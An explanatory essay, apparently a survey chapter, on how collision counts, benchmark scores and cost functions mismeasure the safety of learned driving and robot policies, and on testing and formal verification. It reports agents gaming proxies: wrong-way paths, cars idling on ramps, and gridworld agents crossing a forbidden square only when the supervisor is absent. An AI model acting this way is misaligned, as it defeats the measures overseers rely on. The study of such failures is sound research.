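Not blaming the agent when it is hit from behind is defensible in principle, since few people would call a driver unsafe because another car hit them while they waited at a red light. CARLA, however, counts these collisions as the agent's fault. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a planner in CARLA and found that one of its two main failures was getting hit from behind, in test scenes where another driver ignores a red light. A count that includes such crashes partly measures the behaviour of other drivers.

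A collision rate used to measure safety has to include collisions the agent didn't cause, because people get hurt whoever is at fault. Counting only at-fault collisions makes sense for assigning blame, but it can hide an increase in the total. Suppose that over the same routes one policy causes four collisions and other vehicles hit it twice, while its successor causes one and other vehicles hit it eight times. At-fault collisions have fallen by 75%, but total collisions have risen from six to nine.

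The argument also assumes that the rule can identify an agent's own errors. A result from Jaeger and colleagues casts doubt on this. They replayed recorded human driving in nuPlan, and it earned a collision score of 98.8 out of 100 when the other traffic was also replayed, but 85.6 when the other vehicles could react. The score fell because the traffic departed from the recording and the replayed car couldn't respond, not because the human driver made new errors.

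Planners that can respond scored about the same with replayed traffic as with reactive traffic. CaRL, for example, scored 97.4 and 97.1 respectively. The comparison can't show whether other drivers' braking improves a planner's record much, because a following driver who brakes mostly prevents rear-end collisions, which the score doesn't count.

Which side is right depends on whether the policy affects how often the excluded collisions happen. A developer can test this by running two policies over the same routes in reactive traffic and comparing how often other vehicles hit each one. If the rates match, excluding those collisions doesn't change the comparison. If they differ, the policy has affected them, regardless of who is at fault under the rule. Reporting both the at-fault rate and the overall rate, as the self-play study of simulated drivers does, would show the shift in the invented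 example.

### Planners trained on the benchmark score

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared planners before and after reinforcement learning on NAVSIM's score or a close variant. The first version of the score gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. To confirm this, the researchers built 42 pairs of planned paths that matched in speed and the other scored properties but differed in direction. The wrong-way paths ran an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, yet the mean scores differed by only about 0.00002.

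Some trained planners got worse in exactly this respect. Both figures below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Planner | Benchmark score, before and after | Direction compliance, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 0.863, 0.905 | 0.980, 0.967 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 0.869, 0.903 | 0.980, 0.974 |
| NoRD | 0.738, 0.846 | 0.946, 0.963 |

The losses are small, and NoRD improved on both measures, so leaving direction out of the score did not always lead to a decline. The wrong-way paths had to pass the at-fault collision check, so they scored well only where the recording had no oncoming car in the way. On a real road, an oncoming driver might have to brake or swerve.

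A method called TOAD searches for the path with the highest predicted score, without changing the trained network. On the first version of NAVSIM, which does not score direction compliance, the best-scoring paths gained on the benchmark but complied less. Compliance rose slightly when the search used the second version, which does score it.

The second version also adds a test stage in which traffic responds to the car (*FPD-Drive*, 2026). On this two-stage test, the ReCogDrive planners' gains disappeared. The smaller planner's score fell from 0.278 to 0.270 and the larger planner's from 0.263 to 0.255, changes too small to distinguish from chance. NoRD still improved, from 0.178 to 0.257.

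Adding more rules to the score can make training harder. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that learning directly from the second version can be unstable, because violating any of its hard rules reduces the whole reward to zero. *nuPlan-R* (2025) uses a more lenient criterion, the share of scenarios in which every core measure exceeds 0.5. This would reveal a planner that sacrifices comfort for progress, but not one that sacrifices something no core measure covers.

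Zhu and colleagues also found that a gain from training can depend on the software that carries out the plan. They tested another planner, Qwen-Drive, on 288 difficult scenes. When a controller steered the simulated car along each plan, training reduced road departures from 66 to 27. When the simulator instead moved the car exactly as planned, training increased them from 26 to 111.

None of these measurements records how hard other drivers had to brake. In replayed traffic, other vehicles don't brake for the car, so a planner can't learn to make them yield, though it can learn which contacts are not penalized. In reactive traffic it can learn both behaviors, and a fair test would have to record other vehicles' braking as well as collisions.

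### What more capable agents did at the merge

An older experiment did measure harm to other people, as lost time rather than collisions. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a highway with an on-ramp, where models of human drivers controlled most of the cars and a learned policy controlled the rest. The true objective was short commutes with little acceleration, but the proxy used average speed in place of commute time.

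Smaller neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. In an invented example with 18 cars on the highway and two on the ramp, all 20 cars drive at 22 metres per second if the two merge. If the two wait forever and the others drive at 25, the average speed rises to 22.5. A stopped car can lower the average only by a limited amount, however long its passengers' commute becomes.

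The researchers tried nine proxies in four simulated tasks, and varied network size by factors of 100 to 10,000. With five of the proxies, larger networks tended to score higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective. In four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain size. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration, another kind of capability, also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

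The merge is an extreme case, because average speed and the true objective were negatively correlated there, and the researchers found no negative correlation in the other cases. Even so, automatic detectors that compared each policy with a trusted one were unreliable. They rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one between 53% and 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

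The later paper *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) offers an explanation. Speed is a means of arriving, and the paper proves that even a small reward for an intermediate goal can keep an agent there permanently. In its example, an agent that reaches the final goal must then go a long time with little reward, so it earns a higher average by staying at the intermediate goal. In the traffic test by Laidlaw and colleagues, however, a penalty for straying from a reference policy recovered most of what training on the proxy had lost.

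More optimisation can also help when the reward is better. Jaeger and colleagues first used an established reward that adds up marks for speed, position and heading. When they quadrupled the experience in each training update, the driving score fell from 34 to 2, because on many routes the car earned marks for position and heading without driving. With the same reward, some policies kept the car waiting at green lights until they turned red, which would hold up the drivers behind on a real street. They did this because standing at a red light earned full marks for speed.

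They then rewarded only route progress, with infractions reducing or ending that reward. With this reward, the same increase in experience per update raised the driving score from 21 to 38. In another comparison, 30 times as much training data, with larger updates, raised it from 31 to 64. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the larger ReCogDrive network lost about half as much direction compliance as the smaller one, but two sizes of one design are too few to establish a trend.

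## Benchmarks that score safety separately from the task

CARLA and NAVSIM each combine progress and collisions in one score, so a planner can sometimes make up for a worse result on one with a better result on the other. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two apart. The agent earns reward for the task and incurs cost for unwanted events, and training looks for the policy π that solves

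maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected total reward of an episode, J_c is its expected total cost and d is a limit that the designer chooses.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this as the standard way to express safety requirements. They objected to a fixed penalty for two reasons. The first is that a designer can't check in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. A small penalty leaves the agent unsafe, and a severe one may stop it from learning anything, as with the racing car that stood still. The second is that a fixed penalty doesn't account for the harm an agent may do while it is still learning.

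### How training enforces the limit

The usual method adds a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on cost. The algorithm works with

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

and adjusts the policy to raise L while it adjusts λ to lower it. In practice it repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average the cost.
2. Change the policy a little to increase reward minus λ times cost.
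3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + α(J_c − d)), where α is a small step size.

Suppose the limit is 25, α is 0.035 and λ starts at 0.

| Round | Average cost | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | +1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 35 | +0.35 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 20 | −0.175 | 1.575 |

After the first round, a unit of cost cancels 1.4 units of reward. This penalty rises while the average cost exceeds the limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. Once the cost drops below the limit, the penalty falls again, and the agent has little incentive to become safer. Ray and colleagues count this as an advantage, because most safety requirements have a point beyond which reducing the cost further makes no useful difference. It is an advantage only if the designer has set the limit, d, at that point.

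At any moment, the agent is still training on reward minus a penalty, like the robot vacuum. The multiplier λ changes the size of the penalty but not which events trigger it. A vacuum that reverses into furniture would keep its bumper count below almost any limit, so λ would fall to zero and the algorithm would treat the constraint as satisfied.

Ray and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that developers who use constraints still have to specify what people want, only in the cost function instead of the reward function. They reply that developers can learn cost functions from human data, as they already do with rewards. They also conjecture that a learned rule such as "do not physically strike a human" will transfer between tasks better than a learned reward, since it applies whatever the robot is building. That seems plausible, but any gap in the rule would also carry over to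 new tasks.

### Averages and worst cases

A limit on expected cost does not distinguish many small harms from one large harm when their expected costs are equal. In an invented example, a light contact costs 1 and a severe crash costs 1,000. Policy A has ten light contacts in every episode. Policy B has a severe crash in one episode out of 100 and no contact in the rest. Both policies have an expected cost of 10 per episode.

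| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 10 | 10 |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 10 | 200 |
| Episodes that cost more than 50 | 0% | 1% |
| Average cost if every contact costs 1 | 10 | 0.01 |

Both policies satisfy a limit of 10 on the average. The second row is the conditional value at risk, the expected cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Policy A would meet a limit of 25 on this measure, but policy B would not. A chance constraint limits how often the cost exceeds some threshold, so it is less strict about severity. If it allowed 2% of episodes to have a cost above 50, policy B would pass, even if the crash were ten times worse.

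The last row matters most for benchmarks, because many of them score every contact the same, regardless of severity. Policy B then looks a thousand times safer than policy A. Measuring only the worst 5% of episodes barely helps, since the crash raises their average score only to 0.2. A limit on the worst cases protects against severe harm only if the score reflects severity.

Rare crashes are also easy to miss in testing. Policy B has a 28% chance of finishing 128 test episodes without a crash.

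### What the benchmarks count as cost

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks that measure how well agents respect safety constraints while they train. A robot crosses a cluttered arena to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Ray and colleagues, who designed it, assign each step a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Unsafe events include entering a marked danger zone, pressing the wrong button, and touching a vase, a pillar or a moving object called a gremlin. A robot that leans on a pillar for 50 steps therefore incurs a cost of 50, while one that hits it at full speed and bounces off may incur a cost of 1.

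Which collisions count toward the cost also depends on the difficulty level. In the easier constrained versions, the goal task includes one vase and the pushing task includes a pillar, and the robot can hit either without adding to the cost. An agent could hit the vase in every episode and still finish with zero cost.

Ray and colleagues tested several algorithms on all 18 constrained tasks, with three training runs for each. The figures below are relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. The cost rate is measured over all of training, while reward and excess cost are measured at the end.

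| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| CPO, another constrained method | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier nearly eliminated the excess cost, but it reduced reward by about the same proportion as the cost rate. We can't tell from these averages whether the agents moved more carefully or just moved less. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that meets the limit above every agent that doesn't, so a robot that never moved could outrank CPO.

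Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used successor to Safety Gym, added more tasks, including one that limits how fast a walking robot may go. In June 2026, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues rebuilt and extended some of these tasks in *CRAX* to make simulation much faster. CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and its costs vary more than Safety Gym's.

| Event | Cost in one step |
|---|---|
| Touching a solid obstacle | A fixed amount |
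| Standing in a round danger zone | Rises towards the centre |
| Exceeding a speed limit | A fixed amount by default |
| Rising above a height limit | Rises with the excess |
| Putting a restricted foot on the floor | A fixed amount for each foot |
| Leaving the permitted area | A fixed amount |

Most of these events aren't collisions, and the cost of touching an obstacle doesn't depend on the speed of impact. In the pushing task, only the robot's own contact with hazards adds to the cost, so the block can pass through them without adding any.

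Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier was safe in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, more than any other method, but it had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. Another method, P3O, was safe in 17 and had the highest reward among the safe methods in eight. On two of the easiest tasks, even ordinary PPO, which has no safety constraint, stayed under the limit, so a constrained method's staying under it on those tasks isn't evidence that the constraint made a difference.

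One pair of recorded runs does look like a real improvement, though it covers only one episode per method. PPO drove straight through the danger zones and reached 33 goals. CRPO, a constrained method, went around most of the zones and still reached 31.

### When a lower cost becomes a "safety improvement"

Reporting reward and cost side by side lets readers notice when an agent is no longer pursuing its task, though the text can still emphasise cost. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) trained agents on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks without showing them the cost. The agents received the task reward and 40 cost-free demonstrations per task, which people had recorded with a keyboard. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a network to recognise situations that resemble the demonstrations and penalises the agent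 for being in others. A rival method, VICRL, is designed to infer the constraints themselves. SAC is an ordinary algorithm that does not take safety into account.

Each cell gives reward first and cost second.

| Task | SAC | SafeQIL | VICRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Drive in a circle | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 24.3 / 0 |
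| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push a box | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 7.5 / 0 |

Papadopoulos and Vouros describe the button result as a "76% safety improvement" over SAC. The cost fell by about that much, but the reward became negative. In Safety Gym's version of these tasks, the robot earns reward for moving toward its target and loses it for moving away, so a robot that never moved would score about 0. If the same holds here, SafeQIL earned less reward than a motionless robot would have on both the button and box tasks.

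On the box task, VICRL had a slightly lower cost than SafeQIL, so cost alone would have ranked it ahead, but the researchers write that VICRL effectively failed the task. They also acknowledge that SafeQIL's reward was negative on this task, and they credit a simpler imitation method with the best balance, with a reward of 0.8 and a cost of 88.0.

SafeQIL reduced the cost by less on the goal task. Its cost was 30% lower than SAC's and its reward was 81% lower, so its cost per unit of reward was more than three times SAC's. The human demonstrators earned twice SafeQIL's reward at no cost, so the need to drive safely does not fully explain SafeQIL's low reward.

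The circle task gives much better evidence. SafeQIL's cost was 93% lower than SAC's and its reward was slightly higher than the demonstrators', so it was performing the task as people do when they stay inside the boundary. VICRL did the same at an even lower cost. SAC's reward is a poor basis for comparison here because an agent can earn more by circling outside the permitted area.

SafeQIL trained without access to the cost, so it had no direct way to learn to exploit gaps in that measure. But the researchers tuned the methods' settings to improve the balance between cost and reward, so the cost is not quite a held-out measure. They also used only three training runs per method. SafeQIL's average cost of 70.1 on the button task has a standard deviation of 73.0, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. On their own benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval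 from three runs extends about 40% either side of the average.

### Counting collisions as safety in Unity

Rosser, Walters and colleagues (2022) treat a fall in collisions as a measure of improved safety in *Implementation of Strangely Behaving Intelligent Agents to Determine Human Intervention*, published in the *Journal on Artificial Intelligence*. Their agents are blue cubes in three small worlds built with the game engine Unity. In one they push a block to a target, in another they choose the correct end of a hallway, and in the third they find a switch and knock over a pyramid. The agents also earn a curiosity reward for reaching situations they fail to predict. The researchers first made the agents reckless by varying curiosity, rewards and penalties, and then tried to make them collide less.

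Its main metric is

G / (G + C + 0.001),

where G is the number of goals reached and C the number of collisions. The small constant prevents division by zero, and it gives an agent that does nothing a score of 0, which is a real strength over a bare collision count. But one goal without a collision scores 0.999, and a hundred goals without a collision score 0.99999. An agent can therefore become much less useful with almost no change in its score. The metric also leaves out speed, distance and what the agent hit.

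Rosser and colleagues tried penalizing collisions, ending the episode at a collision, and making the size of the reward depend on the metric or on a correlation statistic. The last two methods brought collisions almost to zero in the block and hallway worlds. In the hallway, agents trained with the different methods reached similar numbers of goals, so they don't seem to have avoided collisions by abandoning the task. In the pyramid world, collisions remained nearly twice as common as goals, and no method scored above 0.4.

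The comparison with the earlier agents is hard to interpret because the researchers also gave the new agents more distance sensors, different rewards and an action that sets their speed to zero, any of which could have reduced collisions. They also contradict themselves about the reward rule based on the metric, giving the larger reward for a score below 0.7 in one description and above 0.7 in another. The metric can't serve as an independent check on agents whose rewards it sets.

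Rosser and colleagues found that agents trained with the new methods reached fewer goals on average, which they attribute to caution. They also warn that a clever strategy learned in training becomes dangerous in new surroundings where the agent can't force an episode to end. They don't describe the strategy, but the agents lost a little reward at every step, so some may have learned to end episodes by crashing, as Hao's arm perhaps did.

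### Scores that the agent never sees

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike and colleagues, each small grid world has a reward that the agent receives and a separate performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures how well it does what the designers want.

In one world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 at every step. The shortest route crosses a yellow square. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. If the agent steps on the square, it loses 30 points when the supervisor is present and none when the supervisor is absent. The hidden performance function subtracts 30 in both cases.

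If the detour takes four extra steps, for example, an unsupervised agent gains 4 units of reward by crossing the square but loses 26 units of performance. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps, and both learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent. An agent that crosses only when the supervisor is absent is never punished, so a record of punishments would show no violations even though the agent crosses the square in half of its episodes. The vacuum's missing rear bumper similarly leaves rear collisions unrecorded, but in this environment the designers can measure the unpunished crossings.

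Leike and colleagues deliberately judge agents by a performance function that the agents are not given, because they expect real rewards to be incomplete in similar ways. This function also measures how well the agent does the task, so an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. The Safety Gym ranking would place the idle agent above the unsafe one.

A person still writes each hidden score for one particular world, and a developer who tuned agents against it would turn it into another target. Leike and colleagues also caution that tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that none exists, so they want to complement tests with methods such as formal verification.

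SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley released in 2019, measures damage more generally. Its worlds follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only with two or three live neighbours. An agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells, and one careless change can collapse a whole pattern several steps later.

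*Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, by Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, uses a task in which the agent builds patterns in marked places and then walks to an exit. The grid also starts with green patterns. Damaging them does not affect the reward but counts as a side effect. To measure this damage, the software runs the world for another 1,000 steps after the agent finishes, and runs the original world for the same total time without the agent. It then compares how often each position holds a green cell in the two runs, and divides the difference by the amount of green in the run without the agent.

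The side-effect score is 0 if the agent leaves every green cell alone and 1 if it destroys them all. In one example, the agent places a cell next to a stable green pattern, and the pattern dies out. Seven green cells would have remained without the agent's interference, and the score is 4/7, or about 0.57.

Burden and colleagues trained two algorithms for different lengths of time and tested each agent on 13,000 episodes.

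| Agent | Training steps | Tasks passed | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5 million | 4.3% | 0.229 |
| DQN | 10 million | 9.8% | 0.268 |
| DQN | 30 million | 29.9% | 0.247 |
| PPO | 5 million | 68.2% | 0.324 |
| PPO | 10 million | 67.8% | 0.241 |
| PPO | 30 million | 70.9% | 0.243 |
| Random actions | None | 9.7% | 0.688 |

DQN's pass rate rose sevenfold with training, while its side effects hardly changed. The agent with the lowest side-effect score passed fewer tasks than random actions did. PPO's side effects fell by a quarter between 5 and 10 million steps while its pass rate barely changed, and further training made no difference.

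PPO did the most damage in episodes where it earned a moderate reward and very little where it earned nearly all the reward available, a pattern the averages don't show. Burden and colleagues suspect that agents do this damage when they have only partly learned the task. Competence and safety can therefore improve together, even though the reward doesn't take the green cells into account.

The side-effect score has two flaws. It treats a world without the agent as ideal, so it would count beneficial changes as damage. It can also exceed 1 if the agent causes extra green cells to grow. But the agents never trained on this score, so they had no incentive to exploit these flaws.

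### Costs for near misses

Some designers try to improve the cost itself by charging for danger before any contact happens. A common ingredient is time to collision, the time until two road users would meet if both kept their current speed and direction. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAP-SRL*, use it to train a simulated car to cross a junction in CARLA while a cyclist runs a red light, one car follows a metre behind and another drives alongside. For each of the three, the near-miss cost at each step is proportional to P · H, with

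P = (1 − TTC/1.5)² if the time to collision TTC is at most 1.5 seconds, and 0 otherwise.

P is 0.11 at one second, 0.44 at half a second and 0.87 at a tenth of a second. H, the potential harm, is the change in the trained car's velocity if the two collided. Unlike a collision count, this cost gives the agent a warning before contact and is higher for a dangerous approach at high speed. Lian and colleagues also set separate limits on actual collisions.

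They compared seven constrained methods, mostly over about 100 test episodes each.

| Method | Near-miss cost | Episodes with a collision | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAP-SRL, the researchers' own | 0.48 | 9% | 13.3 km/h |
| CRPO | 0.51 | 17% | 12.8 km/h |
| Standard Lagrange multiplier | 0.53 | 23% | 11.2 km/h |
| Min-Max | 0.57 | 26% | 11.1 km/h |
| CPO | 0.57 | 34% | 11.0 km/h |
| CUP | 0.63 | 34% | 13.4 km/h |
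| GradS | 0.63 | 46% | 12.8 km/h |

Ranking the methods by near misses gives nearly the same order as ranking them by collisions, which supports using near misses as a proxy. BAP-SRL also drove faster than the standard method, so it didn't avoid collisions by slowing down. PPO without constraints collided in 44% of episodes, including 36% with the cyclist, the most dangerous kind of crash, compared with 2% for BAP-SRL.

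During training, however, GradS lowered its near-miss cost without a matching fall in collisions. One possible reason is that a collision ends the episode, so the car stops accumulating near-miss cost.

An agent could also exploit gaps in the formula. If a 1,500-kilogram car approaches a stationary car of the same mass at 10 metres per second, H is 5. If it approaches a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, H is only 0.57, because hitting the cyclist would barely slow the car, even though the cyclist's velocity would change by 9.4 metres per second. Lian and colleagues partly make up for this by giving the cyclist priority in training. When they gave all three road users the same low priority, collisions with the cyclist rose from 2% to 9% of episodes.

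Time to collision also misses tailgating. Two cars a metre apart at the same speed will never collide if neither changes speed, so P is 0. If the front car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the car behind hits it in 0.63 seconds, which leaves its driver almost no time to react. A penalty on distance, like the one that kept Hao's robot arm clear of the pillars, would cover this case, but it would be the same for a slow approach and a fast one.

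A near-miss cost therefore removes some of the gaps in a collision count but adds others, and like the count, it needs to be checked against a measure the agent was not trained on. The agent in this study trained on both collisions and near misses, but jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was not part of its reward or costs. BAP-SRL had the highest average jerk of any method tested, at 4.66 metres per second cubed compared with 3.29 for the standard multiplier, so its passengers would have had a rougher ride. Lian and colleagues attribute the higher jerk to the braking needed to resolve conflicts, and BAP-SRL did collide with the car behind less often than the standard multiplier, in 3% of episodes instead of 6%.

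## Searching for failures that average collision rates miss

Lian and colleagues tested most of their methods over about 100 episodes each. That is enough to distinguish a 9% collision rate from a 44% one, but far too few to show that a car hardly ever crashes.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a policy collides with probability p in each episode, and the episodes are independent. The chance of n episodes without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 0.05:

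p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. The bound is about 3% after 100 clean episodes and about 0.03% after 10,000. For a firm whose robots make 1,000 deliveries a day, the 3% bound allows up to 30 collisions a day, and the 0.03% bound allows about one every three days.

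According to *Physical AI*, it takes about 356 independent trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% at the 5% significance level. The same calculation for collision rates of 2% and 1% gives about 2,300 episodes per policy, so a test of 100 episodes would usually fail to detect that one policy collides half as often as the other.

The bound covers only situations like those tested, because p is an average over the process that produced the episodes. If a developer draws test rooms at random from 50 scanned flats, the bound applies to further draws from those flats and not to a warehouse. If the episodes were simulated, success in them may barely predict success on the robot, as with the agents that slid along walls. *Physical AI* also warns that robot trials may be correlated, for example because they share a setup or an operator.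 In the extreme case, 10,000 runs of a deterministic policy from the same start in a deterministic simulator are identical, so they count as one test.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has reported. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. Thoroughness matters for the reversing vacuum too. If it completes 10,000 rounds without pressing its bumper, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.03% of rounds for bumper presses, but no limit for how often the robot hits furniture behind it.

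*CORE-RL* (2026) handles records that include some failures. It computes the highest failure probability compatible with the record and certifies a policy only if this bound is no higher than the risk the developer accepts. With an accepted risk of 5% and 90% confidence, a policy needs 45 episodes without a failure, or 77 episodes with one failure, to be certified. Each certificate applies to the noise settings used in the test.

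### Choosing the hardest tests

In random testing, most episodes present situations the agent handles easily. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tried to identify the difficult situations in advance. They trained agents to drive in TORCS, a racing simulator, using a new track for each episode and counting any collision with a wall as a failure. The median agent crashed about once in 1,000 random tracks.

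The researchers trained a second neural network to predict the probability of a crash from the shape of the track. Such a network needs many examples of crashes, and the finished car provided too few. They therefore used records from the car's own training, when less skilled versions had crashed more often, and told the network how far training had progressed in each case. The search then repeated three steps until the car crashed:

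1. Draw 1,000 random tracks.
2. Predict the risk on each track without driving it.
3. Run the car on the riskiest track.

They did the same for a simulated human body that had to stay standing. A fall counted as a failure, and the search chose the starting pose from 10,000 candidates. The table gives the median number of episodes before the first failure, across five agents per task.

| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Median reduction |
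|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

For the standing task, random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, more episodes than the agent was trained on.

A failure found this way may be too rare to matter. The standing agent fell about once in 33 searched episodes but only once in 110,000 ordinary ones, so treating the search record as a failure rate would exaggerate the risk more than 3,000 times. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with a gentler search, which favours risky starts but still samples the others. The estimated failure rate is

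(1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if episode i ends in failure and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the probability of that start in ordinary testing divided by its probability in the search. If the search picks a certain kind of track 20 times as often as ordinary testing would, each crash there counts as a twentieth of a crash. For driving, 750 episodes were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. Random testing needed 11,000.

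The method also helped choose between agents. The researchers compared 50 versions of the standing agent, saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those. The guided method selected a version over three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability didn't rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

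This approach assumes that the weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished one. That assumption would be false for the vacuum. Its early versions drove forwards, so the predictor would learn from their records about chair legs in front of the robot. It couldn't learn about the later rear collisions, because the bumper log wouldn't contain any.

More recent work looks for the conditions under which a robot stops being reliable, instead of for a single crash. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its tests near the failure boundary, the set of conditions in which a policy is expected to succeed half the time, and uses the results to estimate the risk of failure under any given conditions. A policy for a grasping robot must also meet five thresholds at once:

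| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Successful grasps | At least 92% |
| Average time per cycle | At most 1.1 times the baseline |
| Collisions | None |
| Dropped objects | At most 3% |
| Missed grasps | At most 1.2 times the baseline rate |

A robot that avoided collisions by hardly moving would fail because it made too few successful grasps. But the collision threshold becomes stricter as the number of trials grows. A policy that collides in 1% of trials has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision, but almost no chance of completing 1,000.

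### Proving that a network never makes a certain mistake

Even if a search finds no crash, one may still be possible. Formal verification can give a definite answer if the question is narrow enough. The developer states a property by specifying a set of inputs and an output that the network must never give for any of them. A program called a solver then looks for a counterexample, which is an input in the set that produces the forbidden output. If there isn't one, a complete solver can prove it, given enough time.

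In an invented example, a robot has one sensor, which measures the distance x in metres to the obstacle ahead. Its network scores driving forward at 2x + 0.1 and turning at 0.4, and the robot takes the action with the higher score. A forward step causes a collision if x is 0.18 or less, so the property to check is that turning scores higher for every x from 0 to 0.18. Tests at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.14 metres would all pass. But the robot drives forward whenever x is above 0.15, so a solver could return x = 0.17 as a counterexample.

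Real networks are harder to check because they aren't linear. Many consist of units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once the solver fixes which units output 0, the rest of the calculation is linear, and the solver can check that case with ordinary inequalities. A network with 32 such units has up to 4.3 billion cases, so solvers try to rule out large groups at once. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) that worst-case running time still grows exponentially with network size.

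In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) applied this method to the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot. Its network had 32 hidden units and received seven laser distance readings, spaced 30° apart across the front of the robot, along with the distance and direction of the target. The robot could move forward, turn left or turn right.

The researchers trained policies with three algorithms and kept 780 that had succeeded in at least 96% of training episodes. They then checked six properties of each policy. Three concerned collisions in a single step, with an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right. Each of these three required that the policy never move the robot forward when the obstacle was close enough to hit and the robot had room to turn, and the check covered every combination of readings that met those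 conditions.

The other three properties concerned endless turning on the spot, either alternating left and right or going in full circles. Checking these required the solver to link several consecutive decisions. The researchers made this easier by matching the robot's turning angle to the 30° between its sensors, so that after a turn, the readings shift to neighbouring sensors and only one reading is new.

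| Training algorithm | Policies | Can drive into a detected obstacle | Can alternate left and right forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Reinforce | 260 | 256 | 145 |
| PPO | 260 | 236 | 214 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties overall. The two that violated none were trained with PPO. A faster method, which follows the network's gradients to search for bad inputs, found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations and can't prove that a property holds.

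A single counterexample is enough to fail a policy, so these results are compatible with success rates of 96% or more and don't measure how often the robots would crash. Amir and colleagues also ran policies on a physical robot and confirmed that the ones they had flagged did misbehave, so the counterexamples weren't just artefacts of the solver.

Some policies stopped turning in endless circles during training, then started again after further training. The researchers compared versions of each policy saved at five stages and found 21 such reversals with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO, although all three algorithms produced policies with high success rates.

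### What a proved property leaves out

A verified property is a specification, and it can have gaps just as a reward can. The reversing vacuum would satisfy the property "never drive forward into a detected obstacle". So would a robot that never drove forward, though a Turtlebot that did this could only turn, which would probably violate its loop properties.

Amir and colleagues also measured caution directly, by finding how far away an obstacle had to be before the solver could find a case in which the policy moved forward. The only two policies that passed all six properties had the same clean result on collisions, but one needed twice as much distance as the other. The more cautious policy might fail to reach a target close to an obstacle.

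The property also covers only obstacles that the sensors detect. At a distance of 30 centimetres, laser beams 30° apart are about 16 centimetres from each other, so a thin chair leg could stand between them undetected. The robot could then hit the chair even if its network satisfied the property.

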